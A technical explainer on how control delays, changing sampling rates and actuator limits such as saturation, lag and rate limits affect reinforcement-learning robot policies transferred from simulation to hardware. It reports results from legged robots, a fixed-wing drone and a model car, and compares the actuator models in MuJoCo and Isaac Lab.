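It is unclear whether the table's spread of 8.2 is a variance or a standard deviation. The column heading gives it as a variance, σ², but the units are milliseconds, which suits a standard deviation. 95 percent of the simulated ball delays lie between 24 and 56 milliseconds if 8.2 is the standard deviation, or between 34 and 46 milliseconds if it is the variance.

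The simulator draws all five delays at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed throughout. If the measured spread came from variation between messages, the simulator is representing jitter as an unknown constant delay, much as drawing a sensor error once per episode turns noise into bias. Abeyruwan and colleagues list variability in the estimated delays among the things their simulator did not capture accurately.

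### What a late observation leaves out

When observations are delayed, the right command also depends on what the policy has sent since the observation was taken. For example, an observation from 60 milliseconds ago might show a cart at rest on a rail, 10 centimetres to the left of its target. The cart needs a push if the policy has sent nothing since then, but if it has sent three strong pushes to the right, the cart is already moving and may soon need to brake.

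Standard reinforcement learning relies on the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A delayed observation lacks this property because the commands sent since it was measured also affect the present state.

The remedy is to give the policy those commands. For a constant delay of d steps, the *augmented state* at step t is

x(t) = [s(t − d), a(t − d), a(t − d + 1), …, a(t − 1)]

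where s is the state that the late observation describes and a is a command. Starting from s(t − d), the physics and the listed commands determine the probabilities of every possible present state. Older observations and commands add no information, and the Markov property holds again.

The extra input from outstanding commands is often small. A robot with 12 joints, 50 control steps a second and a delay of 60 milliseconds has three outstanding commands, which add 3 × 12 = 36 numbers to the observation. At 200 steps a second, the same delay would add 144.

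How much a policy loses without the list of past commands depends on the task. Ramstedt and colleagues trained the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm on their simplest task with a constant delay of one step. Its results were close to random when it received only the delayed observation, but it learned the task when given the augmented state. The physical Minitaur robot, however, trotted and galloped with a policy that received only the body's tilt, its rotation rates and the motor angles, with no record of past commands. Training had included the latency, and a single step changes little at 150 to 200 steps a second.

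The table-tennis policy also receives no list of past commands. Its input is the current observation and the previous seven, spanning 93 milliseconds. Commands from roughly the last 100 milliseconds have not yet affected the joint readings, so this history does not show them directly. After further training on the real robot, policies of this design still sustained rallies averaging 22 hits. Some policies evidently work without all the relevant information that an augmented state guarantees.

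The guarantee assumes that s is the complete state, so a biased or noisy reading remains a problem no matter how many commands accompany it. The list of commands also covers only what the policy did. If somebody pushed the robot 30 milliseconds ago, neither the list nor an observation from 60 milliseconds ago includes the push.

### Late observations and late commands

A constant delay affects the policy in the same way whether the observations or the commands are late. If observations arrive three steps late, the policy has s(t − 3) and chooses a command that acts on s(t). If commands take effect three steps late, it has s(t) and chooses a command that acts on s(t + 3). In both cases, three earlier commands act between the state the policy has and the state its new command acts on. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with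 Random Delays* that only the sum of the observation, computation and execution delays matters for the decision. A round-trip measurement like the one on the Minitaur is therefore enough to set up the buffer.

Differences in latency matter on robots with one feedback loop inside another. The Minitaur's microcontroller runs a simple position controller for each motor, with less latency than the policy's loop. If a simulator fed the policy's delayed readings to this inner controller, the simulated joints would be less stable than the real ones. Tan and colleagues therefore model the two latencies separately.

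A single total delay also fails when components have different delays. On the table-tennis robot, the mean delay from a reading to a response ranges from 93.5 milliseconds (arm reading to linear-axis response) to 111 milliseconds (ball reading to arm response). With several sensors, the list of past commands has to go back far enough to cover the oldest reading in the observation.

Random delays also break the equivalence. If an observation arrives after a newer one, the policy misses that reading, but the robot's motion is unaffected. A command that arrives out of order in this way never runs, so the robot moves differently.

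### When the delay becomes part of the state

If the delay varies, the list of commands is no longer enough, and the policy also needs the age of the observation. Suppose the policy has the last five commands and an observation of unknown age. An observation that is one step old already reflects four of those commands, while one that is four steps old reflects only one, so the two cases imply different present states.

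Ramstedt and colleagues formalise this as a *random-delay Markov decision process*, with the state

x = (s, u, ω, α)

Here s is the newest observation available and u contains the last K commands, where K is the largest possible total delay. The observation delay ω is the age of s in steps, and α is the delay of the last command that influenced s. When no new observation arrives, the simulator repeats the old one and ω rises by one. When a newer one arrives and ω falls from 3 to 1, the observation jumps forward by three steps of motion. If both delays are constant, they add no information, and the definition reduces to the augmented state for constant delay.

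A real robot has to measure these delays while it runs. Ramstedt and colleagues propose tagging each observation with the time stamp of the last command applied before capture. The policy's computer finds that command in its list, and the command's position gives the total delay. Splitting this total into ω and α also requires synchronised clocks or an equivalent.

Even with a complete state, delay makes learning harder because a command's effects appear only after ω + α steps. SAC reuses recordings made by earlier versions of the policy, so their command lists are out of date. The researchers' algorithm, *Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic*, replaces the old commands with ones that the current policy would have sent. The recorded observations remain valid as long as none of the replaced commands could yet have affected them, so the algorithm can use several steps of reward at a time to estimate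 how good a state is. It clearly outperformed SAC given the same augmented state, both at a constant delay of five steps and with the recorded WiFi delays. Under the WiFi delays, however, every algorithm tested failed to control the simulated four-legged "Ant".

### Waiting for the slowest observation

Lee and colleagues replace a random delay with a constant one, so any method designed for constant delays applies. Their *conservative agent* holds each observation until it reaches the maximum delay, however early it arrives. If delays range from 1 to 20 steps, the policy always acts on an observation 20 steps old. The agent needs an upper bound on the delay but doesn't need to measure each delay. In practice, it still needs a sequence number on every observation to put them in order, and a lost message would violate the bound.

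The researchers combined the agent with BPQL, a learning algorithm for constant delays, and tested it on six simulated tasks. On Ant, it scored 3,680, 2,745 and 1,977 with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. BPQL with the delay held constant at each maximum scored 3,762, 2,832 and 2,079, so the conversion works as intended. Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic scored only 908, 343 and 258, although it does not have to wait.

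BPQL is probably just a more effective learning algorithm for these tasks. Its results don't show that old observations are better than fresh ones, because a policy can always store a fresh observation and use it later, so the best possible policy cannot do worse by receiving it early. The simulated setting also reduces the disadvantage of waiting, since it requires policies to use observations in order, one per step. Once a single observation takes 20 steps to arrive, the policy uses every later one at least 20 steps late too. Under the rule that keeps only the newest observation, the average age would be 5.3 steps, and waiting until each observation was 20 steps old would discard a great deal of information.

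### Merging states that mean the same thing

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. In a world with 100 states and 3 possible commands, a delay of five steps gives 100 × 3⁵ = 24,300 augmented states. Many of these are redundant because they lead to the same current state. If a robot was last seen in cell 4 of a corridor and has since moved right twice, it is now in cell 6. A robot last seen in cell 8 that has since moved left twice is also in cell 6, so the best command is the same for both.

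*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the present state. If the physics is deterministic, at most 100 merged states remain in the example, and merging loses nothing. The amount of training data needed then grows no faster than it would without delay. If the physics is random, exact matches are rare, but the method can merge nearly equivalent states, and the paper bounds the resulting loss.

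Finding equivalent states is impractical when positions and velocities are continuous, so the practical version realigns recorded observations and commands as if there had been no delay, trains a policy on them, and trains the delayed policy to choose similar commands. This shortcut is exact only for deterministic physics. In tests with a delay of 10 steps, random errors in the executed commands, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the maximum command, reduced its scores to between 65 and 84 percent of their noise-free values, and BPQL's to between 69 and 89 percent.

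The benefit appears mainly at long delays. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, the method scored 5,226 with a delay of 5 steps, about the same as BPQL's 5,216. With a delay of 20 steps, it scored 4,089, compared with 2,861 for BPQL and only 111 for SAC with the plain augmented state. A step in this task lasts 50 milliseconds, so 20 steps last one second, far longer than the delays measured on the table-tennis robot. In the benchmark's one-legged Hopper task, 20 steps last only 160 milliseconds, and the method scored 1,819 against BPQL's 1,527. These scores average performance over all of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

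Delayed homomorphic learning assumes a fixed delay of a known number of steps. Lee, Kim and Han leave random delays to future work and suggest using the conservative agent to convert them to fixed delays first. The combined method would need only an upper bound on the delay, but it would always act on the oldest observation.

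## What happens when the real delay or sampling rate differs from the simulated one?

Delay lowers performance even when the simulator models it perfectly, because a controller that reacts late corrects errors less well. A policy loses more if it trains with one delay and runs with another. Suppose a policy trained without delay scores 100 without delay but only 40 on a robot with 60 milliseconds of delay, while a policy trained with that delay scores 80 on the same robot. The delay itself then accounts for 20 of the 60 lost points, and the mismatch accounts for the other 40, which are the only points a better simulator can recover.

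### How much delay costs a policy that trained with it

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured the first kind of loss in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They built a suite of simulated tasks with adjustable imperfections and used four of the tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. A buffer delayed either the observations or the commands by 0 to 20 control steps. For each setting, the researchers trained agents with two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, five times over 30,000 episodes. They averaged the scores from the last 100 episodes, so each agent was scored with the delay it had trained with.

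Scores fell as the delay grew, and late observations lowered them about as much as late commands, as expected from the equivalence of the two. Late rewards had a much smaller effect. On most tasks, the score did not drop significantly until the reward was about 100 steps late, although it dropped sooner for the humanoid. A late reward makes learning harder, but the trained policy does not use the reward, so it can still react on time.

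These curves probably overstate the performance loss that delay makes unavoidable. As the paper describes them, the agents received only each task's ordinary observations, without the list of outstanding commands that an augmented state contains. Some of the loss may come from this missing information, and some from slower learning.

In another test, the agent chose a command only every few steps, and the simulator repeated it in between. This represents a computer too slow to process every observation. Scores again fell as the number of repeats rose. The four-legged robot tolerated repetition better than the cart and the walker, although it has more joints and sensor readings. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its greater natural stability. A robot that stays upright by itself can go longer between corrections.

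They also simulated faulty sensors. A *stuck* sensor repeats its last reading for some steps, and a *dropped* sensor sends a default value instead. Both faults reduced scores considerably, but brief sticking did less harm than brief dropping. One likely reason is that a stuck reading is just a delayed one, usually still close to the true value after three steps, whereas a default value can look like a sudden jump.

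The researchers then combined the imperfections. The "easy" combination delays observations and commands by 3 steps each and rewards by 10. It also adds mild noise to observations and commands, occasional one-step sensor faults, ten meaningless extra inputs and small changes to the simulated body or joints. Each of these alone had left performance close to the best possible. The table gives D4PG's scores.

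| Combination | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

In the easy combination, DMPO scored slightly lower than D4PG on the cart and the walker and much lower on the four-legged robot (568 against D4PG's 788). DMPO's humanoid score fell from 788 without imperfections to about 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the difficulty surprising. Part of it comes from the delays adding up. In the easy combination, 3 steps of observation delay and 3 of command delay total 6 steps. The total rises to 12 in the medium combination and 18 in the hard one, where each command also lasts for three steps. We can't tell from the combined scores how much of the loss the delays caused.

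The same study tested policies under conditions that they had not trained with, but it changed physical properties such as the length of the pole, not the delay. Many of those policies failed completely. The study's delay results don't show the effect of a mismatch, because it tested each agent only with delays that the agent had seen in training.

### What a policy learns from one constant delay

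If every training episode has the same delay, the policy gains nothing by estimating it. Training builds that value into the network, much as it does with a constant sensor bias.

A cart moves by exactly the commanded distance at each step, and its observed position is two steps old. The policy adds its last two commands to that position to get the current one, then commands the whole remaining distance. From 10 centimetres away, the cart reaches the target in one move, the fewest possible, and stays there.

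Now suppose the real observation is three steps old. The cart still reaches the target in one move. But at step 3, the latest observation shows the starting position, and the first command is no longer among the last two. The policy calculates that the cart is 10 centimetres away and sends a second full correction, which pushes it 10 centimetres past the target. Later corrections repeat this error, and the oscillation grows.

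A delay shorter than the simulated one also causes a growing oscillation. If the observation is only one step old, at step 2 it already shows the cart at the target. The policy still adds the first command to that position, calculates that the cart has overshot by 10 centimetres, and sends the cart back to the start.

A more cautious policy makes the same calculation but corrects only half the error at each step. The table compares the two policies' largest errors between steps 11 and 15, after a start 10 centimetres from the target.

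| Share of the calculated error corrected per step | Real delay 1 step | Real delay 2 steps (as in training) | Real delay 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm |
| Half | 0.6 cm | less than 0.01 cm | 0.6 cm |

At the training delay of two steps, the cautious policy is slower, taking four steps to bring the error below 1 centimetre. Training at that delay alone would favour the policy that corrects everything at once, even though it becomes unstable if the delay is one step shorter or longer. Training across all three delays would favour something more like the cautious policy, which is slower at two steps but stable at all three delays.

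A policy that receives no past commands cannot count a command's effect twice. It can only react more or less strongly to the delayed position. In this example, any reaction strength that is stable at a two-step delay is also stable at shorter delays. So a delay longer than in training is a risk for both kinds of policy, while a shorter one is mainly a risk for a policy that uses its past commands to predict the present state.

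A policy can also come to depend on the constant sampling rate it was trained with. An object moving at 1 metre per second shifts by 2 centimetres between readings at 50 hertz and by 4 centimetres at 25 hertz. A network that was trained only at 50 hertz and estimates speed from the difference between successive readings would react at 25 hertz as if the object were moving twice as fast. Each of its commands would also stay in force for twice as long.

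### A walking robot trained without latency

Tan and colleagues measured latency on the four-legged Minitaur robot and found 3 milliseconds in the loop that controls the motor angles and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the loop through the policy. A control step in their simulation lasts about 6 milliseconds, so the policy's observations are roughly three steps old. They write that policies trained without this latency often start to oscillate on the robot and eventually fail.

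At the trot's 2-hertz frequency, 17 milliseconds of delay adds a phase lag of only about 12 degrees, so it mostly affects the quicker corrections that keep the robot upright.

The researchers compared three ways of training the trot. The first used the standard Bullet simulation, without latency or a realistic motor model. The second added random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons, each lasting 0.06 seconds. The third combined the pushes with simulated latency and a better motor model. For each method, they trained 100 controllers with different settings and random seeds, picked the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each three times on the robot.

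All the chosen controllers did well in simulation. On the robot, the first two groups performed poorly, while the third did about as well as in simulation. Training with strong pushes therefore did not make up for the missing latency and motor model.

The third group differed from the second in two respects, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Tan and colleagues report that controllers trained without either one of the improvements did not work on the real robot, but they give no figures for that test. Picking the best 3 of 100 controllers by their simulated returns may also have widened the gap, because it favours those that exploit instant feedback, if the simulator offers it.

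Galloping showed the same pattern. Training in the standard simulation produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Training with latency and the motor model produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

More recent work on robot arms also tends to correct several actuator errors at once. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) estimated the friction, motor inertia and motor delay of an industrial arm from recorded movements. With all three set to zero, the simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by about 7 degrees (root mean square). With the estimated values, they differed by less than 2 degrees. The researchers then trained with motor delays of zero, one or two steps and varied the other parameters around their estimates. On the real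 arm, the final camera-based policies inserted a peg in 85 percent of attempts but a drawer in only 15 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute failures on the most sensitive movements, such as flipping the drawer, to small remaining control errors. Joint friction was large on this arm, so correcting the delay may have contributed little to the improvement in simulated joint angles.

### An aircraft trained with ten times its estimated delay

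In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), Bøhn, Coates and colleagues trained a policy to control the roll and pitch of the Skywalker X8, a 3.8-kilogram unmanned aircraft. The policy sets the angles of the two control surfaces on the wings every 20 milliseconds.

On its first flights, the aircraft oscillated in ways that had not appeared in simulation, especially in pitch. The oscillations were so strong that the researchers had to halve the policy's outputs to keep the aircraft in the air. This halves the loop gain, which usually increases the delay margin.

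The researchers first suspected that their model overestimated how much the air damps pitching. They cut that damping parameter to a tenth and retrained, but the aircraft still oscillated significantly. They then estimated the actuation delay at about 10 milliseconds. When they took a policy trained with that delay and raised the delay in simulation, it oscillated much as the real aircraft had, and the effect depended on the size of the increase.

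Finally, Bøhn and colleagues trained a policy with a constant delay of 100 milliseconds, which almost eliminated the oscillations in flight. They believe this greatly overestimates the real delay, but they kept the setting and name it as one of the factors crucial to the transfer. The resulting controller responded to changes in the desired roll and pitch about as well as ArduPlane, a widely used autopilot, although it settled at slightly wrong angles. It also flew in wind averaging about 12.5 metres per second, 70 percent of the aircraft's cruising speed.

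It seems odd that training with the wrong delay worked so well. Bøhn and colleagues explain it by a larger phase margin. Take a simple linear loop that is stable with any delay up to 100 milliseconds. If the real delay is 10 milliseconds, 90 milliseconds remain unused. At a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, they are worth

5 × 0.09 = 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees

of phase margin. The loop can spend this margin on any source of phase lag, such as a slow actuator or an error in the aerodynamic model. The oscillations therefore do not prove that delay was the main error in the simulator. The wind-tunnel model was visibly wrong about pitching moments, and a policy with extra phase margin would tolerate some of that error too.

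Like the cart's policy, this one could use its past commands to predict, because its input covers the last ten sets of measurements, each with the command before it. At 50 steps a second, a 100-millisecond delay leaves five commands outstanding, and the history includes all of them. A version that received only the latest set never learned to stabilise the simulated aircraft consistently in the training time the researchers tried. This result fits the need for an augmented state, but the history also helps the policy adapt to aerodynamics that change from episode to episode.

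Unlike the cart's policy, this one tolerated a delay much shorter than the one it was trained with. It probably helped that the researchers also penalised abrupt changes in the commands and varied the aerodynamic parameters during training. Varying the parameters makes exact prediction impossible, which discourages the policy from relying on it. The researchers published no table of flights that separates the effects of these measures from the effect of the longer delay. A policy that relies more on prediction might still become unstable if the training delay is too long.

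### When latency and sampling interval change together

The delay on a robot can change while it runs. *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports timing measurements from DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale self-driving model car. Its policy network took 15 to 20 milliseconds to run on the graphics processor and up to 34 on the main processor. The camera nominally took an image every 33 milliseconds, but the actual interval varied from 20 to 45. On a separate plug-in accelerator, a small network's running time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 16 when other networks shared the device.

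The researchers tested how such changes affect a policy trained with fixed timing, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in the PyBullet simulator. They trained three ordinary networks and three recurrent ones, which carry a memory from step to step. In training, a new observation arrived every 4.12 milliseconds and each command took effect at once. Both kinds of policy failed when execution latency was 8.24 milliseconds or more.

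These policies' failure can't be attributed to 8 milliseconds of delay alone, because the test also lengthened the sampling interval to match the latency, so that the policy could still respond to every observation. In training, each command starts as soon as the observation arrives and lasts 4.12 milliseconds, so the observation behind it is 2.1 milliseconds old on average. With a latency of 8.24 milliseconds, the command starts 8.24 milliseconds after the observation and lasts another 8.24, so the average age is 12.4 milliseconds. The policies were therefore acting on observations that were, on average, about six times as old as in training, and each command lasted twice as long.

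The recurrent networks also failed, despite their memory. Memory lets a network work out the current delay from how long commands take to have an effect, but learning to do this has no benefit in training if the delay never changes.

Sandha and colleagues also cite two results from other groups. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm with randomly varying time steps, and its success rate on hardware was 89 percent, compared with 29 percent without that variation in training. Xie and colleagues found that their two-legged robot quickly fell over with a sensing delay of 10 milliseconds.

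### Covering many delays with one policy

Training across a range of delays can help with a mismatch, but it can also lower the best performance a policy reaches. A policy that cannot identify the current delay has to use one response for every delay in the range, as the cautious policy does with the cart.

Tan and colleagues trained controllers on a simulated Minitaur robot while varying ten properties, including latency from 0 to 40 milliseconds and the control step from 3 to 20 milliseconds, and adding random pushes. They then tested the controllers while changing one property at a time. Controllers trained with the variation scored lower on average than those trained without it, but their scores changed less from one test to the next. The averages pool all the properties, so they do not show how much latency contributed to the lower scores. The paper plots one comparison in detail, for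 the robot's inertia. The controller trained without variation had the higher peak in that comparison but could lose much of its performance when the inertia changed. On the real robot, training with variation narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance, and with the best combination of methods all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall.

Much of this cost should disappear if the policy knows the delay, because it can then respond differently at each one. Sandha and colleagues give it two extra inputs:

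input = [observation, execution latency, sampling interval]

A robot can measure both the latency and the sampling interval while it runs. However, the network's computation time for the current step is unknown until the network finishes, so in practice the latency value has to be a recent measurement or one that the software enforces.

The researchers trained policies on HalfCheetah with and without the two extra inputs, using the same range of timings for both, with latencies up to about 41 milliseconds and some jitter. The table gives the highest average reward during training, over three networks of each kind.

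| Network | Timing not given | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 857 | 1,199 |
| Recurrent | 974 | 1,278 |

When timing varied during training, memory helped, but the two extra timing inputs helped an ordinary network far more. The recurrent networks also needed about four times as many training iterations. The policies with timing inputs also did better in tests where the latency changed at every step, as it might on a computer with a varying load.

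For the car, the researchers trained three policies of each kind in simulation with latencies from 10 to 120 milliseconds. They then ran the policies on a real track and used software to add enough delay to hold the latency at 20, 60 or 100 milliseconds. The speeds in the table come from the simulated track.

| Latency | Laps completed, timing given | Laps completed, timing not given | Mean speed, timing given | Mean speed, timing not given |
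|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 1.50 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1.45 m/s | 1.44 m/s |
| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 1.40 m/s | 1.45 m/s |

At 1.45 metres per second, the car travels 14.5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, and the edge of the real track is only 26 centimetres from the centre line. The policies that knew the latency slowed down as it rose, mainly in bends. The others drove at the same speed whatever the latency and swung from side to side around the centre line.

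All three latencies lie within the training range, so the difference between the two groups measures the benefit of having information about the delay rather than the effect of an unfamiliar delay. Even with that information, the number of completed laps fell from 20 to 13. Part of this drop is presumably unavoidable because the policies react late, but the experiment did not include policies trained only at 100 milliseconds, which would show how large that part is.

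The six-lap differences at 60 and 100 milliseconds could each be due to chance. The combined difference, 30 of 48 laps completed against 18 of 48, is harder to dismiss, because it would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100 if all the laps were independent. But each group consists of just three trained networks that drove repeatedly, so one unusually good or bad network could account for much of the difference.

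## How are actuator saturation, lag and rate limits simulated?

A delay passes on each command late but unchanged. A real actuator also alters the command, because it has a maximum output and needs time to reach a new one. The *actuator model* is the part of the simulator that turns a command into the torque, force or deflection delivered. In the ideal case it does nothing:

output = command

### Clamp, lag and rate limit

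The simplest addition is a clamp, which represents saturation:

output = clip(command, −limit, +limit)

The function clip returns the command if it lies between the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. If the limit is 30 degrees, commands of 35 and 50 degrees both move a control surface to 30 degrees.

A first-order lag makes the output approach the command gradually:

rate of change of output = (command − output) / T

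After a sudden change of command, the output of a lag with time constant T covers 63 percent of the distance to its new value in time T and 95 percent in 3T. A lag looks much like a delay of length T when commands change slowly, but the two differ when commands change quickly. At a frequency of 1/T radians per second, the lag shifts the output by 45 degrees and reduces its amplitude to 71 percent, whereas a delay of T shifts it by 57 degrees and does not change the amplitude. A slow motor simulated as a delay therefore follows rapid commands at full amplitude.

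A rate limiter lets the output move towards the command by at most the rate limit R times the time step Δt:

new output = output + clip(command − output, −RΔt, +RΔt)

Suppose a control surface has a rate limit of 60 degrees per second, and a policy running at 50 hertz commands a step from 0 to 20 degrees. The surface moves at most 1.2 degrees per control step, so it takes 0.33 seconds, or 17 steps, to reach 20 degrees. After 0.1 seconds it has reached 6 degrees.

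With an ideal actuator in training, the surface angle always equals the last command, so the policy can infer the angle from its own commands. On the aircraft, that inference is wrong for a third of a second. If the aircraft turns too slowly during that time, the policy may command more deflection, which does not make the surface move any faster. This delay can cause oscillations. Adding the measured surface angle to the observation gives the policy the missing information, but the policy still has to train with the rate limit to learn how to use it.

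Unlike a lag, a rate limit has an effect that depends on the size of the command. At a limit of 60 degrees per second, a 2-degree step takes 0.033 seconds. For a sinusoidal command, the peak rate is the amplitude times the frequency in radians per second. The surface can therefore follow a command with an amplitude of 2 degrees at up to 30 radians per second (almost 5 hertz), but one with an amplitude of 20 degrees only up to 3 radians per second (about half a hertz). An engineer who tests the actuator only with small movements may never notice the limit.

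Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, combine all three effects in a compact form. For a single actuator it is

rate of change of output = clip((clip(command, ±limit) − output) / T, ±R)

With T = 0.05 seconds and R = 60 degrees per second, the surface moves at full speed until it is R × T = 3 degrees from its target, then slows like an ordinary lag. Gaudio and colleagues put this filter inside their controller so that its commands respect the limits, but the same equation can serve as an actuator model. They write that control designers often account for magnitude limits but ignore rate limits.

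### An aircraft control surface with both limits

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a policy in simulation to control the roll, pitch and airspeed of the Skywalker X8, the type of aircraft that some of them later flew with a learned controller. Each of its two control surfaces, called elevons, has a second-order response:

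angular acceleration = ω₀² × (command − angle) − 2ζω₀ × angular rate

The natural frequency ω₀, which sets the speed of the response, is 100 radians per second. The damping ratio ζ, which sets how far the surface overshoots, is 1/√2, giving an overshoot of about 4 percent. The simulator also limits the surface's angle to ±30 degrees and its rate to ±200 degrees per second.

For large commands, the rate limit matters most. With it, the surface takes about 0.11 seconds to first reach the target of a 20-degree step, or 11 control steps at the policy's 100 hertz. Without it, the surface would get there in 0.033 seconds, with a peak rate of about 910 degrees per second. A developer who copied the natural frequency and damping but left out the rate limit would therefore simulate large movements about three times too fast. Any step from rest larger than about 4.4 degrees reaches the limit.

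The simulator also has to apply the limits in the right place. The policy commands an elevator angle for pitch and an aileron angle for roll, although the aircraft has neither surface. The simulator converts them to elevon angles:

left elevon = elevator + aileron

right elevon = elevator − aileron

If the policy asks for 20 degrees of elevator and 20 degrees of aileron, the left elevon should move to 40 degrees and the right one should stay at 0. The left elevon stops at 30, so the aircraft gets only 15 degrees of elevator and 15 of aileron. Clamping the elevator and aileron commands at 30 degrees each would not reproduce this loss, because both commands are within that limit.

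The throttle has a simpler model, a first-order lag with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. Bøhn and colleagues added no sensor noise, and their actuator equations contain no pure delay. In simulation, the policy coped with wind it had not trained with, but the tests did not vary the actuators, so they did not measure the effect of errors in the actuator limits.

### Motors that weaken as they speed up

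The torque available from an electric motor depends on how fast it is turning. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so less current flows. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* gives the equation used in the MuJoCo simulator:

torque = clip((K/R) × (V − K × speed), −K × i_max, +K × i_max)

V is the applied voltage, R is now the winding resistance, K is a motor constant and i_max is the maximum allowed current. At a fixed voltage, torque falls linearly from the stall torque at zero speed to zero at the no-load speed, except where the current limit keeps it lower.

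Take a motor with a stall torque of 60 newton-metres, a no-load speed of 15 radians per second and a current limit that caps torque at 40. Up to 5 radians per second, it can deliver the full 40 newton-metres. At 12 radians per second, it can deliver only

60 × (1 − 12/15) = 12 newton-metres

in the direction of motion. A simulator with a fixed clamp would still allow 40. In the opposite direction, the generated voltage adds to the supply, so the motor can brake with the full 40. A policy trained with a fixed clamp would therefore find that a fast-moving leg brakes as it did in simulation but accelerates much less.

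Developers also have to choose which current limit to use. Data sheets usually list a continuous limit, set by heat, and a peak limit that is typically 5 to 10 times higher and applies only for short periods. A simulated robot held to the continuous limit is too weak to jump, while one allowed the peak limit at all times can hold a strenuous pose indefinitely. MuJoCo can track the temperature of a motor's winding and model how heating raises its resistance and lowers the torque at a given voltage. According to Google DeepMind, MuJoCo does not model how real actuators reduce the current limit as the motor heats up.

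### Rate limits in MuJoCo and Isaac Lab

MuJoCo's direct-current motor has optional rate limits on its current and its setpoint. The current's rate limit also restricts how fast the torque can rise, but it works only if the developer gives the winding an electrical time constant. Otherwise, the current adjusts instantly and MuJoCo ignores the limit. The setpoint's rate limit, called slew, is the closest match to the rate limiter described above.

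Isaac Lab is a framework for training robots on NVIDIA's simulator. Its *isaaclab.actuators* documentation page lists several actuator models based on a PD controller, which sets the torque from the joint's position and velocity errors. These include an ideal model with a torque clamp, a DC motor whose torque limit depends on speed, a model with delayed commands, and one whose torque limit depends on the joint angle. The page also lists two neural-network models. None of the listed models limits how fast the command or the torque can change.

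| Effect | MuJoCo | Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Torque clamp | yes | yes |
| Torque that falls with speed | yes | yes |
| Delayed commands | yes | yes |
| Limit on how fast the setpoint moves | yes, in the DC motor | not among the listed models |
| Limit on how fast the torque changes | yes, through the motor current | not among the listed models |

Isaac Lab can limit joint speed. If a developer simulates a control surface as a hinged joint, this also limits how fast the surface deflects. But the limit is easy to set incorrectly. When the physics engine handles the PD control, Isaac Lab ignores `velocity_limit`, and the developer has to set `velocity_limit_sim` instead. In the DC motor model, `velocity_limit` is the no-load speed, at which the motor's torque reaches zero, according to a Google DeepMind comparison that covers Isaac Lab.

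All the actuator models in Isaac Lab extend a common base class, so a developer can add a rate limiter in a few lines of code. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes a newer library for Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, in which developers assemble an actuator from an optional delay, a controller and one or more clamps.

### Learning the actuator model from measurements

Some actuators are too complicated for these equations. The four-legged robot ANYmal has a spring between each motor and its joint, and its commands pass through several layers of software, each with its own delay. An earlier model of this kind of actuator had nearly 100 parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the equations with a small neural network trained on measurements from the robot.

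The network predicts the torque at one joint from the joint's velocity and position error (the difference between commanded and actual angle), each taken now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. The history lets the network infer what the robot cannot measure, such as the state of the motor's internal controller. Hwangbo and colleagues advise making this history longer than the communication delays and the mechanical response time combined.

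To collect data, a simple controller moved the feet up and down in sine waves of 5 to 10 centimetres at 1 to 25 hertz, while the researchers pushed the robot by hand. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, as they do in walking. The 12 joints have identical actuators, so less than four minutes of recording at 400 hertz produced more than a million samples. The researchers used 90 percent of the samples to train the network to predict the measured torque. Networks trained on a narrower range of frequencies produced unnatural oscillations in simulation.

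On the remaining data, the network's typical torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal actuator that delivers every commanded torque instantly. When trained policies later moved the robot, the errors rose to 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the ideal actuator. The network's larger error illustrates that a learned model is most accurate for movements like those in its training data.

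The researchers then trained walking policies by the same procedure with three actuator models. With the ideal model, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. The same happened with an analytical model that ran the actuator's control code and included several delays, even after more than a week of tuning by hand. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without falling, and its average speed was within 2.2 percent of the commanded speed. A separate policy for running reached 1.5 metres per second on the robot and 1.58 in simulation, while using the motors' maximum torque and speed.

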